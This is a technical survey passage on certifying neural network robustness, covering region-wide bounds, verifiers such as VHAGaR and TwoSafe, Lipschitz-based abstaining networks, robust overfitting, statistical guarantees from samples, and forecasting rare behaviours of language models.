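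Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish two ways to narrow the region. One is to assume that inputs follow the distribution of the training data, but this makes unusual inputs unlikely without ruling them out, and the distribution may also change after training. The other is to write explicit constraints that exclude impossible combinations of features. Izza and Marques-Silva knew of no earlier work on robustness that used such constraints.

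Constraints can replace the confidence threshold only if they separate the classes. Suppose the meaningful inputs in the one-dimensional example run from −5 to −1 and from 0.5 to 5. Inputs in different classes are then at least 1.5 apart, which gives a region-wide bound of 1.5 without a threshold. But this bound holds only if the perturbed input must also be meaningful. An attacker who can submit any number can move the input 0.5 into the negative class by changing it by slightly more than 0.5. If the meaningful inputs form a single connected region that contains both classes, the bound is zero again.

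## How is a region-wide bound computed, and for how large a network?

A region-wide bound is a 2-safety property, meaning a statement about pairs of runs, so a verifier has to compare the same network's behavior on two inputs. Athavale and colleagues (2024) point out that rules against leaking secrets through a program's output have the same form. They use the standard technique, self-composition, which feeds x to one copy of the network and x′ to another and treats the two copies as a single larger network.

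A check of local robustness also involves x and x′, but x is known, so the verifier can run the network on x once and then search for x′ only within ε of it. Many ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout such a small neighbourhood, so they act as linear functions there. Over a whole region, most units can be either on or off in both copies of the network. A network with 15 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁵ (32,768) on/off patterns, and two copies have up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

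A small network from the 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues shows what a verifier has to find. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ + h₂

The first unit is always on, and the second is on only when x₁ exceeds x₂. The score s is 2x₁ when x₁ is larger and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. The network classifies an input as positive when s is at least 1, so the logit gap is |s − 1|. If x₁ and x₂ each change by at most ε, the score changes by at most 2ε. An input with 60% confidence has a gap of 0.405, so the one-sided bound at τ = 60% is about 0.20. The inputs (0.70, 0) and (0.50, 0) are as close as the bound allows. Larger networks have no such short formula, so a program has to search for the bound.

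### A mixed-integer program

Cheng and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The unknowns are the input x, the change r, and the value of every unit in both copies of the network.

A ReLU unit turns its input u into h = max(0, u), which is not linear. The program therefore gives each unit a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as any value that u or h can reach:

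h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ bM, h ≤ u + (1 − b)M

With b = 1 these constraints force h = u, and with b = 0 they force h = 0. The remaining constraints describe a confident input that changes class:

- The original class m leads every other class j by the required logit gap: zₘ(x) ≥ zⱼ(x) + ln α.
- After the change, at least k other classes have caught up with m. A variable cⱼ, again 0 or 1, marks each class that has: zⱼ(x + r) ≥ zₘ(x + r) − M(1 − cⱼ).
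- A variable tᵢ is at least rᵢ and at least −rᵢ, so minimising the sum of the tᵢ minimises the l1 size of the change.

The solver runs this program once for each class m, and the smallest result is the bound for the network. For the two-input classifier with α = 1.5 and k = 1, it would return 0.20.

Solvers first let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but the answer too optimistic. They then fix one variable at 0 and at 1, solve both versions, and repeat this with other variables until the optimistic answer matches the best whole-number solution. A needlessly large M slows this down. In the example, the input to h₂ lies between −1 and 1, so M = 1 is enough. With u = 0 and b = ½, the constraints then allow h to be as large as 0.5, although its true value is 0. With M = 10,000 they allow 5,000, so the fractional problem contains almost no information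 about the network.

Cheng and colleagues find a smaller M for each unit by tracing the possible range of values through the network, then reduce it further by solving small optimisation problems over a few layers at a time. They measured the speed-up on single known images. For one image and a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, the solver had not finished after an hour with M = 10,000, but it took 66 seconds with the smaller values of M and a rule to settle the units in early layers first.

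The networks with whole-region bounds were much smaller. For an agent network with 15 hidden units, the bounds took at most 1.5 seconds per class. For driving networks with 70 hidden units, each bound took between 86 seconds and 37 minutes on 360 parallel threads. The fastest run had a probability ratio of 78 and the slowest had a ratio of 2.3. A higher ratio leaves fewer inputs to search, but the slowest network also had twice as many inputs as the fastest.

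### Finding the lowest safe confidence

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute their smallest safe logit gap δ, for a fixed set of perturbations, with a verifier named VHAGaR. A condition on every input in a continuous region can't go into a mixed-integer program directly. VHAGaR instead looks for the most confident input that a permitted perturbation can push out of its class:

maximise δ such that, for some x and some permitted r, gap(x) ≥ δ and class(x + r) ≠ class(x)

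Every input whose logit gap is larger than δ is safe. For the one-dimensional classifier with logits x and 0, δ = 1 when the input can change by up to 1.

Each vulnerable input the solver finds raises the lower bound on δ, and each group of cases it rules out can reduce the upper bound. A user can stop the solver at any time and still have a valid range for δ.

VHAGaR shortens the search by using relations between the two copies of the network. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, all other pixels are identical in both copies. Every first-layer unit that doesn't receive the blackened pixel also has the same value in both, so a single variable can record whether it is on, instead of one per copy. A unit that receives the pixel with a positive weight can only have a lower or equal value after the perturbation. In a worked example with six ReLU units, these relations remove three of the 12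 on-off variables.

VHAGaR also runs an attack that searches over inputs as well as perturbations. It starts from up to 10,000 dataset images and random images with a wide range of confidences. Gradient steps then change each image and its perturbation together, to raise the confidence of the image while pushing its perturbed copy into another class. The highest confidence at which the attack succeeds gives the solver a lower bound, so it can skip all cases with lower confidence. In an experiment on two networks that classify digits, the shared relations and the attack together made the search 78.6 times faster. Most of the speedup came from the relations, since adding the attack to them made the search only 1.7 times faster.

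Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons for up to three hours per pair of classes. They report gaps as percentages of the largest gap that the network gives to any input of the class. The mean distance between VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an earlier verifier that they extended with a binary search. Marabou's figure is large because its average upper bound was above 100% for every perturbation they tried, and a guarantee that applies only to gaps above 100% covers no inputs.

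### The same question asked of samples and of the region

The same experiments show how much a search over samples can miss. For each of 70,000 dataset images, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimated whether a permitted perturbation could change the class, and recorded the largest gap among the vulnerable images. VHAGaR's lower bound was on average 9.2 times that gap. Both searches take the worst case of the same quantity, for the same classifier and perturbation, and differ only in the set of starting inputs, so the ratio directly compares samples with a region. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also report a ratio of 25.6 for random inputs, but that baseline averages over its inputs, so the ratio compares a maximum with a mean.

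In an extreme case, blackening a 5 by 5 square in the corner of a digit image did not change the class that the 550-neuron digit network gave to any sampled image, yet VHAGaR found vulnerable inputs with gaps of up to 9%. Digit images usually have black corners already, so the perturbation leaves them unchanged, but the region also contains images with bright corners.

Results for l-infinity changes show what this means for a guarantee. All gaps are percentages of the largest possible one, averaged over pairs of classes:

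| Network | Neurons | ε | Smallest safe gap | Largest vulnerable gap among samples | Largest gap of any dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained on attacked images | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 26% | 73% |
| Digits, trained on attacked images | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 42% | 73% |
| Digits | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 12% | 30% |
| Digits | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 18% | 30% |
| Digits | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 12% | 42% |
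| Clothing | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 16% | 46% |

At ε = 0.1, a common limit for handwritten digits, the smallest safe gap in both networks is larger than the gap of any real image. The guarantees are correct, but judging by these averages, they cover only artificial inputs. At 0.05, the guarantees for the first and fifth rows cover some dataset images. For the other two networks, the range is too wide to tell whether they do.

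Rotations give even higher figures. On the 550-neuron digit network, a one-degree rotation can change the class of inputs whose gap is at least 71% of the largest gap, compared with 30% for the most confident dataset image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call such results counterintuitive. A likely explanation is that the vulnerable inputs are fine-grained noise, which a tiny rotation blurs or rearranges much more than it would a pen stroke.

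### Following the difference between two runs

The earlier verifier by Athavale and colleagues (2024) handles a threshold on the softmax probability. It gives the two copies of the network to Marabou and replaces the softmax function with a linear approximation. It can also find the lowest confidence at which the guarantee holds, using a binary search. The published tests covered networks with up to 15 ReLU units. The approximation error grows with the number of classes and can reach 0.40 with five classes. The verifier may therefore compute a confidence of 90% for an input when the true confidence is 50%, and report a violation that doesn't exist.

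TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in June 2026, bounds the difference between the two runs directly. It describes sets of inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a number that can be anything from −1 to 1. For the two-input network and ε = 0.1, the first coordinates of x and x′ are

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05a, x₁′ = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05a′

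where e, a and a′ each range from −1 to 1. The shared term moves both inputs together, and the other two move them apart by at most 0.1. These formulas produce every pair of values between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, and no other pairs. The second coordinates have the same form.

Linear layers turn one zonotope into another without error, and so does a ReLU unit that is always on or always off. A unit that can switch, such as h₂, needs an approximation with an extra term for the error. In the example, the score's true range is 0 to 2, but the approximation gives 0 to 3.

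The error terms cause more trouble when a verifier compares two runs. If it approximates each run separately, subtracting the results allows a difference of up to 1 even when both runs receive the same input. TwoSafe avoids this by passing through the network a third zonotope that contains only the difference between the runs. For identical inputs, this difference stays at 0.

With ε = 0.1, the inputs to h₂ differ by at most 0.2 between the runs, and the unit passes on somewhere between none and all of that difference. Its output difference is therefore half the input difference, give or take 0.1. Adding the difference in h₁ limits the difference in the score to 0.3, whereas subtracting separate approximations would allow 1.2. The true maximum is 0.2. Three thresholds then lead to three outcomes for the one-sided guarantee:

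- At τ = 60%, a confident input has a score at least 0.405 away from the boundary. A difference of 0.3 can't bridge that, so the guarantee holds.
- At τ = 57%, the distance is 0.28. The guarantee is true, but a limit of 0.3 is too loose to prove it. The verifier has to divide the set of pairs into smaller sets and repeat the calculation.
- At τ = 54%, the distance is 0.16, and there is a real violation. The inputs (0.59, 0) and (0.49, 0) have scores of 1.18 and 0.98.

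Dividing the region at x₁ = 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss the violation in the last pair, because its two inputs fall in different halves. TwoSafe instead divides the range of e, which gives one set with x₁ from 0 to 0.55 and another from 0.45 to 1. The second set contains both inputs.

For each set, TwoSafe solves a linear program for every pair of different classes to check whether the first run could confidently choose one class and the second run the other. If none of these programs has a solution, the set is safe. If one does, TwoSafe runs the network on the candidate pair of inputs to check whether the violation is real.

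### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of two hours per run. This table lists the thresholds at which they proved each guarantee:

| Task | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | One-sided, proved at τ | Two-sided, proved at τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.001 and 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| Classifying particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90%, 99% | 80%, 90%, 99% |
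| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70%, 99% | 60%, 70%, 99% |
| Recognising activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | all five, 60% to 99% | all five, 60% to 99% |
| Recognising activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 90%, 99% |

For the particle network, the one-sided runs at 60%, 70% and 80% and the two-sided runs at 60% and 70% timed out. The one-sided run for the aircraft network at 60% also timed out. The only violation was for the activity network, at ε = 0.01 and a two-sided threshold of 60%. The same pair also violates the one-sided condition, which settles that case even though the one-sided run ran out of memory.

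The 2024 method proved the guarantee only for the bar exam network. On the other three networks, it either ran out of time or memory or reported a violation within seconds. Athavale and colleagues inspected these violations wherever TwoSafe had proved safety and found that all were false.

The increase from 15 to 500 ReLU units therefore reflects two methods for a softmax threshold, not the field as a whole. VHAGaR had produced bounds for a network of 2,077 neurons in 2024. It uses a threshold on the logit gap, and its lower and upper bounds didn't always meet, so its results are not directly equivalent to those for a softmax threshold.

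The number of units is also a poor guide to difficulty. TwoSafe took 1.4 seconds for the activity network at ε = 0.001 and τ = 60%, but couldn't settle the 80-unit particle network at the same values. The activity network was trained with a method that penalises large weights, which tends to make proofs easier. Similarly, VHAGaR at ε = 0.05 closed the range for the 2,077-neuron network in five minutes, but not for the 550-neuron digit network in three hours.

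The aircraft guarantee, which may be empty, also covers only a small region, because three of the five inputs stay within intervals 0.05 to 0.08 wide on the normalised scale. Even so, the proof took almost two hours and 168,798 divisions at a two-sided threshold of 60%, and about two and a half minutes and 2,838 divisions at 99%.

### Networks made of logic gates

Another approach is to use a type of network that is easier to verify. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) replace the weighted sums with logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and returns one, and training determines which of the 16 possible operations it performs. The inputs are also encoded as bits, by sorting each number into one of at most 20 intervals. Each class has a block of output bits, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most ones. Its confidence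 is that class's share of all the ones.

Kresse and colleagues encode two copies of such a network as a single logical formula, with the conditions that the two inputs are close, the first answer has high confidence and the answers differ. They give the formula to a SAT solver, which either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The method uses no approximation, but its guarantee applies to inputs sorted into intervals, so the smallest possible change is one interval.

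The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and were trained on five tabular datasets. The fairness test was a search, to within 0.05, for the lowest confidence at which changing a person's gender or ethnicity never alters the answer. The search finished within eight hours for all networks except those for German credit data with more than 100 gates per layer. In each case, some input was also confirmed to reach the threshold, so the guarantees are not empty. This fairness problem is easier than robustness to small changes in every feature, because the two inputs may differ only in the sensitive attribute.

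### Networks that abstain near the boundary

A Lipschitz constant L that holds over the whole region can replace the search altogether, because a logit gap above εL rules out a change of class within ε. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson build this test into the classifier in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). They add an extra class, which means that the network gives no answer. If c is the class with the highest logit and Lⱼ is the constant for the gap between c and class j, the score of the extra class is

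z_abstain(x) = max over j ≠ c of ( zⱼ(x) + εLⱼ )

The network outputs c only if z_c(x) is larger than this score, which proves that no input within ε of x has a different highest logit.

Training treats the extra class like any other. No training example has it as the correct label, so a high abstaining score increases the loss. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 1, the sample at 2 has logits of 2 and 0 and an abstaining score of 1. The extra class increases the sample's loss from 0.13 to 0.41, even though the network already classifies it correctly and safely. Training can reduce the loss by widening the gap between the logits or by lowering L.

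For l2 changes, a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and a ReLU unit never increases a difference. In the two-input network, both layers have a constant of √2, so their product, 2, serves as L. This value is exact where x₁ exceeds x₂, but elsewhere the score changes by at most √2 per unit of distance. At the input (0, 0.5), the gap is 0.5 and the true distance to the boundary is 0.35, but the Lipschitz bound is 0.25. With ε = 0.3, the network would abstain there unnecessarily.

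Such overestimates multiply from layer to layer, so a deep network trained without regard to L might abstain on almost every input. One remedy is to use weight matrices that preserve length, which have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also cite work from 2022 that uses Lipschitz bounds to train networks to resist l-infinity changes.

This approach avoids two problems of a fixed confidence threshold. Multiplying all logits by ten also multiplies L by ten, so the network abstains on the same inputs. And if a guarantee covers hardly any useful inputs, you can see this in the test results, because the network abstains on most of those inputs. However, the approach restricts the network: a small L limits how sharply its logits can distinguish similar inputs, which can reduce accuracy.

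### Exactness, scale and cost

| Method | Result | Exactness | Largest network tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program (2017) | Smallest harmful change at a fixed probability ratio | Exact for ReLU networks if the solver finishes | 70 hidden units | Up to 37 minutes per class on 360 threads |
| Two copies in Marabou (2024) | Verdict at fixed τ and ε | Proofs valid, but some violations false | 15 ReLU units | About 2 seconds for 7 units; timeouts at 80 |
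| VHAGaR (2024) | Smallest safe logit gap for fixed perturbations | Valid range that narrows with time | 2,077 neurons | Up to 3 hours per pair of classes |
| Logic gates and a SAT solver (2025) | Lowest safe confidence | Exact for sorted inputs, to within 0.05 | 900 gates | Up to 8 hours |
| TwoSafe (2026) | Verdict at fixed τ and ε | Proofs and violations valid, but some cases unsettled | 500 ReLU units | 0.7 seconds to almost 2 hours |
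| Lipschitz bound with an extra class (2021) | Answers that are safe at a fixed ε | Valid, but abstains more than necessary | No search to limit the size | Special training, then one run per input |

The first five methods search for a harmful pair, and all but the logic-gate method can analyse a ReLU network after ordinary training. The Lipschitz method needs no search, so it suits large image networks best, but a developer has to choose it before training. The methods could also be combined by running a search on a small Lipschitz-bounded network to measure how far its true region-wide bound exceeds the ε that its design guarantees.

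## What can a finite sample say about inputs outside it?

Searching a whole region is feasible only for fairly small networks, so most robustness figures come from samples. How well such a figure applies to other inputs depends first on whether the classifier was trained on the same samples. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training points, so distances measured at those points can overstate the classifier's robustness elsewhere.

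Robust accuracy can be perfect on the samples but low over the whole input region, as an extreme variant of the five-sample example shows. Suppose the true class is negative below 0 and positive from 0 upwards. A classifier gives the right class to every number within 0.5 of one of the five samples and the wrong class to every other number. Each sample then has a Δ of 0.5, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 is 100% on the samples. For inputs spread evenly from −5 to 5, ordinary accuracy is 50% and robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 is 14%. The classifier is right at the input 0.9, for example, but a change of just over 0.1 alters its answer.

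### Robust overfitting

Neural networks show a milder form of this problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, longer runs seldom harm test accuracy. In adversarial training, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. On CIFAR-10 the peak comes shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. These are their results for l-infinity changes, converted from error rates:

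| Data set | ε | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Ordinary accuracy, peak | Ordinary accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

"Peak" means the point in training with the highest robust accuracy on test images. On the first three data sets, ordinary test accuracy rose slightly after the peak, while robust test accuracy fell by about seven or eight points. A developer who watched only ordinary test accuracy would have missed this drop. Measuring robustness on the training images would not have revealed it either, because that continues to improve.

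The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of a smaller network that was most robust on them. Its robust accuracy on test images was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version that was most robust on the test images themselves. Larger networks reached higher peak robust accuracy, but it still declined with further training. Early stopping also removed most of the apparent advantage of newer training methods. The basic method peaked at 56.8%, while the published figure for TRADES, a leading method at the time, was 56.6%.

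Later work, such as *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), measures the problem as robust accuracy on training samples minus robust accuracy on test samples. This gap is 27 points for the attack-trained network of Wang and colleagues. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the decline after the peak is more severe when training uses larger limits and fairly mild at 2/255.

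The decline occurs mostly because test images end up closer to the decision boundary. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared individual test images when robustness peaked and at the end of training. A substantial share were still classified correctly but were no longer robust, which suggests that fitting noise in the training images had moved the boundary towards them. The average minimal perturbation over training samples would not reveal this. In the small digit networks of Bosman and colleagues, critical values for training and test images did not differ significantly, but a developer can't assume the same of a large network after long adversarial training.

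Theoretical results partly explain the gap. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) proves an upper bound on the gap that grows with ε and the number of training steps. The proof requires convex losses, which deep networks don't have. Zhang and colleagues point to an analysis that attributes part of the gap to the maximisation inside adversarial training, which makes the training loss less smooth. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data.

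The decline may be avoidable. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough. Their proof constructs these networks directly, so it doesn't show that training will find one. They also conclude that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

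### What independent samples establish

Samples that played no part in training permit much firmer conclusions. Let p be the failure share, meaning the probability that a new input has a class-changing perturbation within ε, and let p̂ be the share of failures among n independent samples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

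Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With at least 95% confidence, the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true value for 1,000 samples and within 1.4 points for 10,000. Halving this margin takes four times as many samples. The margin does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

The same inequality applies to the average minimal perturbation if no distance can exceed a known maximum B, but the error bound is B times as large. In the one-dimensional example, no distance exceeds 5, so 1,000 samples determine the mean to within about 0.21.

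The conclusion is stronger if none of the samples fails. If a fraction p of inputs fail, the probability that n independent samples all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because ln 20 is close to 3. A thousand samples without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of inputs fail. This is the same argument used earlier for random perturbations of a single input, applied here to randomly sampled inputs.

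Both calculations assume that the evaluator can recognise a failure. If an attack misses some failures, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the share of inputs on which the attack finds one.

Reusing the sample also weakens the guarantee. If a developer saves a network after each of 200 passes through the training data and compares all 200 versions on the same 1,000 samples, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 4.3 points for one version to 6.7 points for all 200 at once. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the versions err independently. Rice and colleagues compared successive stages of one network, which may be why choosing among them on 1,000 images made the result only 0.2 points worse.

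### Why samples can't bound the minimum over a region

A failure share below 0.3% is compatible with a region-wide bound of any size, including one close to zero. Suppose a classifier has a large bound above some confidence threshold. For any finite set of inputs, a second classifier could have identical logits on all of them but jump to a different, highly confident answer inside a tiny ball that contains none of them. We can't tell the two classifiers apart from their outputs on the sample. Measuring the exact Δ at each sampled input rules out a different answer only within distance Δ of that input.

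A finite sample can give guarantees about inputs outside it if we assume the classifier is smooth. If the logit gap has Lipschitz constant L and equals g at a sample, the classifier assigns that sample's class to every input less than g/L away. With enough samples, these guarantees would cover the whole region except a strip along the decision boundary, where the gap is small.

Covering the whole input space with samples takes too many of them. For images with 784 pixels, suppose a grid uses ten brightness values per pixel, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so that every image lies within 0.05 of a grid point in l-infinity distance. The grid needs ten points for one pixel, 100 for two and 10⁷⁸⁴ for all 784. Using only two values per pixel would still require about 10²³⁶ points, and some images would be 0.25 away from the nearest one. Verifiers avoid listing points by analyzing whole sets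 of inputs at once. VHAGaR used this approach to find vulnerable inputs that the classifier labels with far more confidence than any in the data sets.

### Guarantees for all but a small share of inputs

Between an estimate for one fixed limit and a bound for every input lies a guarantee that allows a small share of exceptions. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, relax the region-wide definition with a confidence threshold in this way. For a random input X, they guarantee that

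P(Δ(X) < ε | conf(X) ≥ τ) < q/m

where m is the smallest share of inputs that must reach the threshold τ, and q is the smallest probability that the sample can reliably detect.

The method draws independent inputs from the data distribution and plots each as a point in a plane, with its confidence and its distance to the nearest class change as coordinates. For a given ε and τ, the violations are the points in one corner of the plane, where confidence is high and the distance is short. A large enough sample very probably contains a point from every such corner that has probability q or more. In that case, any corner without a sampled point has probability below q. Dividing this bound by m bounds the probability of a violation among confident inputs. The required sample size depends on the shape of the corners, not on the number of pixels or classes.

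With q = 0.0001 and m = 0.01, Blohm and colleagues need 989,534 samples to conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of the inputs above the threshold have a distance shorter than ε. With q = 0.0025 and m = 0.05, 31,635 samples are enough, but the bound rises from 1% to 5%. The result holds for every combination of ε and τ with an empty corner, even if the user chooses them after seeing the data. Most of the 989,534 samples are needed to allow that later choice, since about 53,000 samples with none in the corner would be enough for one combination fixed in advance.

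The guarantee applies to the distance the evaluator measures. If that distance is a certified lower bound on Δ, the guarantee also applies to the true distance. If it comes from an attack, the guarantee only limits how often that attack will find a shorter distance on new inputs.

Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks for classifying digits and CIFAR-10 images, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. Verification runs took between 12 seconds and about five hours. In 211 of 230 runs, the results on 10,000 separate test images agreed with the guarantees. The violations in the other runs were slight. In the worst case, 1.7% of confidently classified test images fell below the guaranteed distance, compared with the 1% allowed.

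Some violations are unsurprising because the samples were not independent draws of new images. Blohm and colleagues produced the samples by adding random noise to validation images. Each data set contains only 60,000 or 70,000 images, so a sample of 989,534 must include many noisy versions of the same images.

Their theorem also shows how sensitive the guarantee is to such mismatches. If an event's probability can differ by up to Λ between the sampled and real distributions, the permitted share rises from q/m to (q + Λ)/(m − Λ). With q = 0.0001 and m = 0.01, a Λ of 0.001 raises it from 1% to 12%. At Λ = 0.005 the share exceeds 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

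### Guarantees that also average over perturbations

Two related methods sample perturbations as well as inputs, so they don't guarantee robustness to the worst perturbation. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses probably approximately correct (PAC) verification, which gives an estimate whose error is small with high confidence. It estimates the share of inputs at which at most a fraction t of random perturbations change the predicted class. The inputs come from a program that draws handwritten characters in 50 classes by choosing random pen strokes.

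Plain sampling is impractical for the values of t that interest them. When they sampled 100,000 perturbations around each of 25 characters, they could not settle the question for any character at t = 10⁻¹⁰. They therefore ran multi-level splitting, which builds up rare failures in steps, on 60 characters. They used those results to learn to predict the failure fraction of other characters from the average and spread of the logit gap under 200 random perturbations. With 800 characters in total, the estimated shares were 95.0% at t = 10⁻⁵, 86.4% at 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5% at 10⁻¹⁵.

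By Hoeffding's inequality, a share measured over 800 characters can be off by up to 4.8 points at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover the error added by the predictions for the other 740 characters. Li and colleagues report that their estimates varied little when they repeated the procedure, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points at t = 10⁻⁵ and 2.8 points at t = 10⁻¹⁵. However, repetition would not reveal an error that every run shares.

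*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) drops the fraction t from the final figure. Its "tower robustness" is the probability that the classifier correctly labels a random input after a random perturbation. The name comes from the tower law, which allows averaging first over the perturbations of each input and then over the inputs. Tower robustness is therefore an average-case measure over both perturbations and inputs.

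To bound it, they test at each input whether at most a share κ of perturbations causes a mistake, with an error rate of at most α. For κ = α = 10%, 22 random perturbations without a mistake are enough to pass. If A is the share of inputs that pass, the lower bound is

(1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α)

At these settings the bound can't exceed 73.6%, even if every input passes. Smaller values of κ and α raise this limit but require more perturbations per input. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with changes of up to 8/255, the highest lower bound Mu and Lim obtained was 90.6%, for a network trained on the noisy copies with the highest losses. The second-highest was slightly above 80%, for a network trained on attacked images. The formula assumes A is known exactly, but 10,000 images determine it only to within 1.4 percentage points.

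In *PRBench*, the same two kinds of training ranked in the opposite order under attack. High tower robustness therefore can't replace any of the worst-case measures.

### Generated inputs as a stand-in for unseen ones

A generative model can produce as many images as an evaluator wants, unlike a fixed data set. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, train one such model per class. Each model turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image such as a face. Small changes to the code alter features of the face instead of individual pixels, so if the model is good, the perturbed image still looks realistic.

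To keep it realistic, they have to stop the changes from pushing codes into parts of the latent space that the model never learned. If a code l follows a standard normal distribution, adding noise spreads it out too far. They correct this by shrinking the result:

l′ = (l + sδ)/√(1 + s²)

where δ is standard normal noise and s its strength. The new code l′ then has the same distribution as l. For worst-case measurements, they shrink l in the same way and search for the smallest further change that makes the classifier give the wrong class. Averaging these distances gives a latent version of the average minimal perturbation.

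The results disagree with those for pixel changes. On a task of labelling faces as female or male, training on noisy images raised the average l2 distance in pixels from 0.0041 to 0.0143, after scaling for image size, but the average latent distance for generated faces fell slightly, from 0.069 to 0.064. On faces and on photographs of bedrooms and churches, latent distances correlated with ordinary accuracy rather than with pixel distances. On handwritten digits, the pixel and latent measures agreed.

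These figures depend on the generative model as well as the classifier. At s = 0.5, about half of the smallest changes to faces produced visible flaws, so the failures might not occur with real photographs. Generated images can also be too easy to classify. All five classifiers that Buzhinsky and colleagues tested on faces, and all five on scenes, were more accurate on generated images than on real ones, in one case 97.5% compared with 93.5%.

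Generating more images can make the sampling error arbitrarily small, but it doesn't reduce the bias from differences between generated and real images. If the probability of an event can differ by up to Λ between the two, so can the failure rate. A million generated images without a failure would bound the failure rate near three in a million for generated images, but only near Λ for real ones.

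### The worst of many future inputs

A low failure share can still mean that a failure is almost certain in use. If each input fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure among n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After 1,000 clean samples, p could still be 0.3%. At that rate, the probability of a failure among the next 1,000 inputs is 95%. Keeping the risk of a failure over a million inputs below 1% requires a p of about one in a hundred million. Supporting that claim by sampling alone would take about 300 million clean samples.

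The problem is acute for language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries before the models answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. A language model's answers vary at random, so every query i has its own probability pᵢ of producing an unwanted behaviour. That probability can be informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test. With one answer per query, the overall risk becomes

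1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high although no single query is dangerous. For 100,000 queries with a probability of one in 100,000 each, it is 63%.

The largest pᵢ among n queries tends to grow with n, and Jones and colleagues extrapolate that growth. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and rank the queries by score. Extreme value theory, which also underlies CLEVER, suggests that for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases linearly with that score. Jones and colleagues therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

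The line means that −ln p for the top query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so −ln p shrinks by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives a probability of about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The tail method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating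 it, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method.

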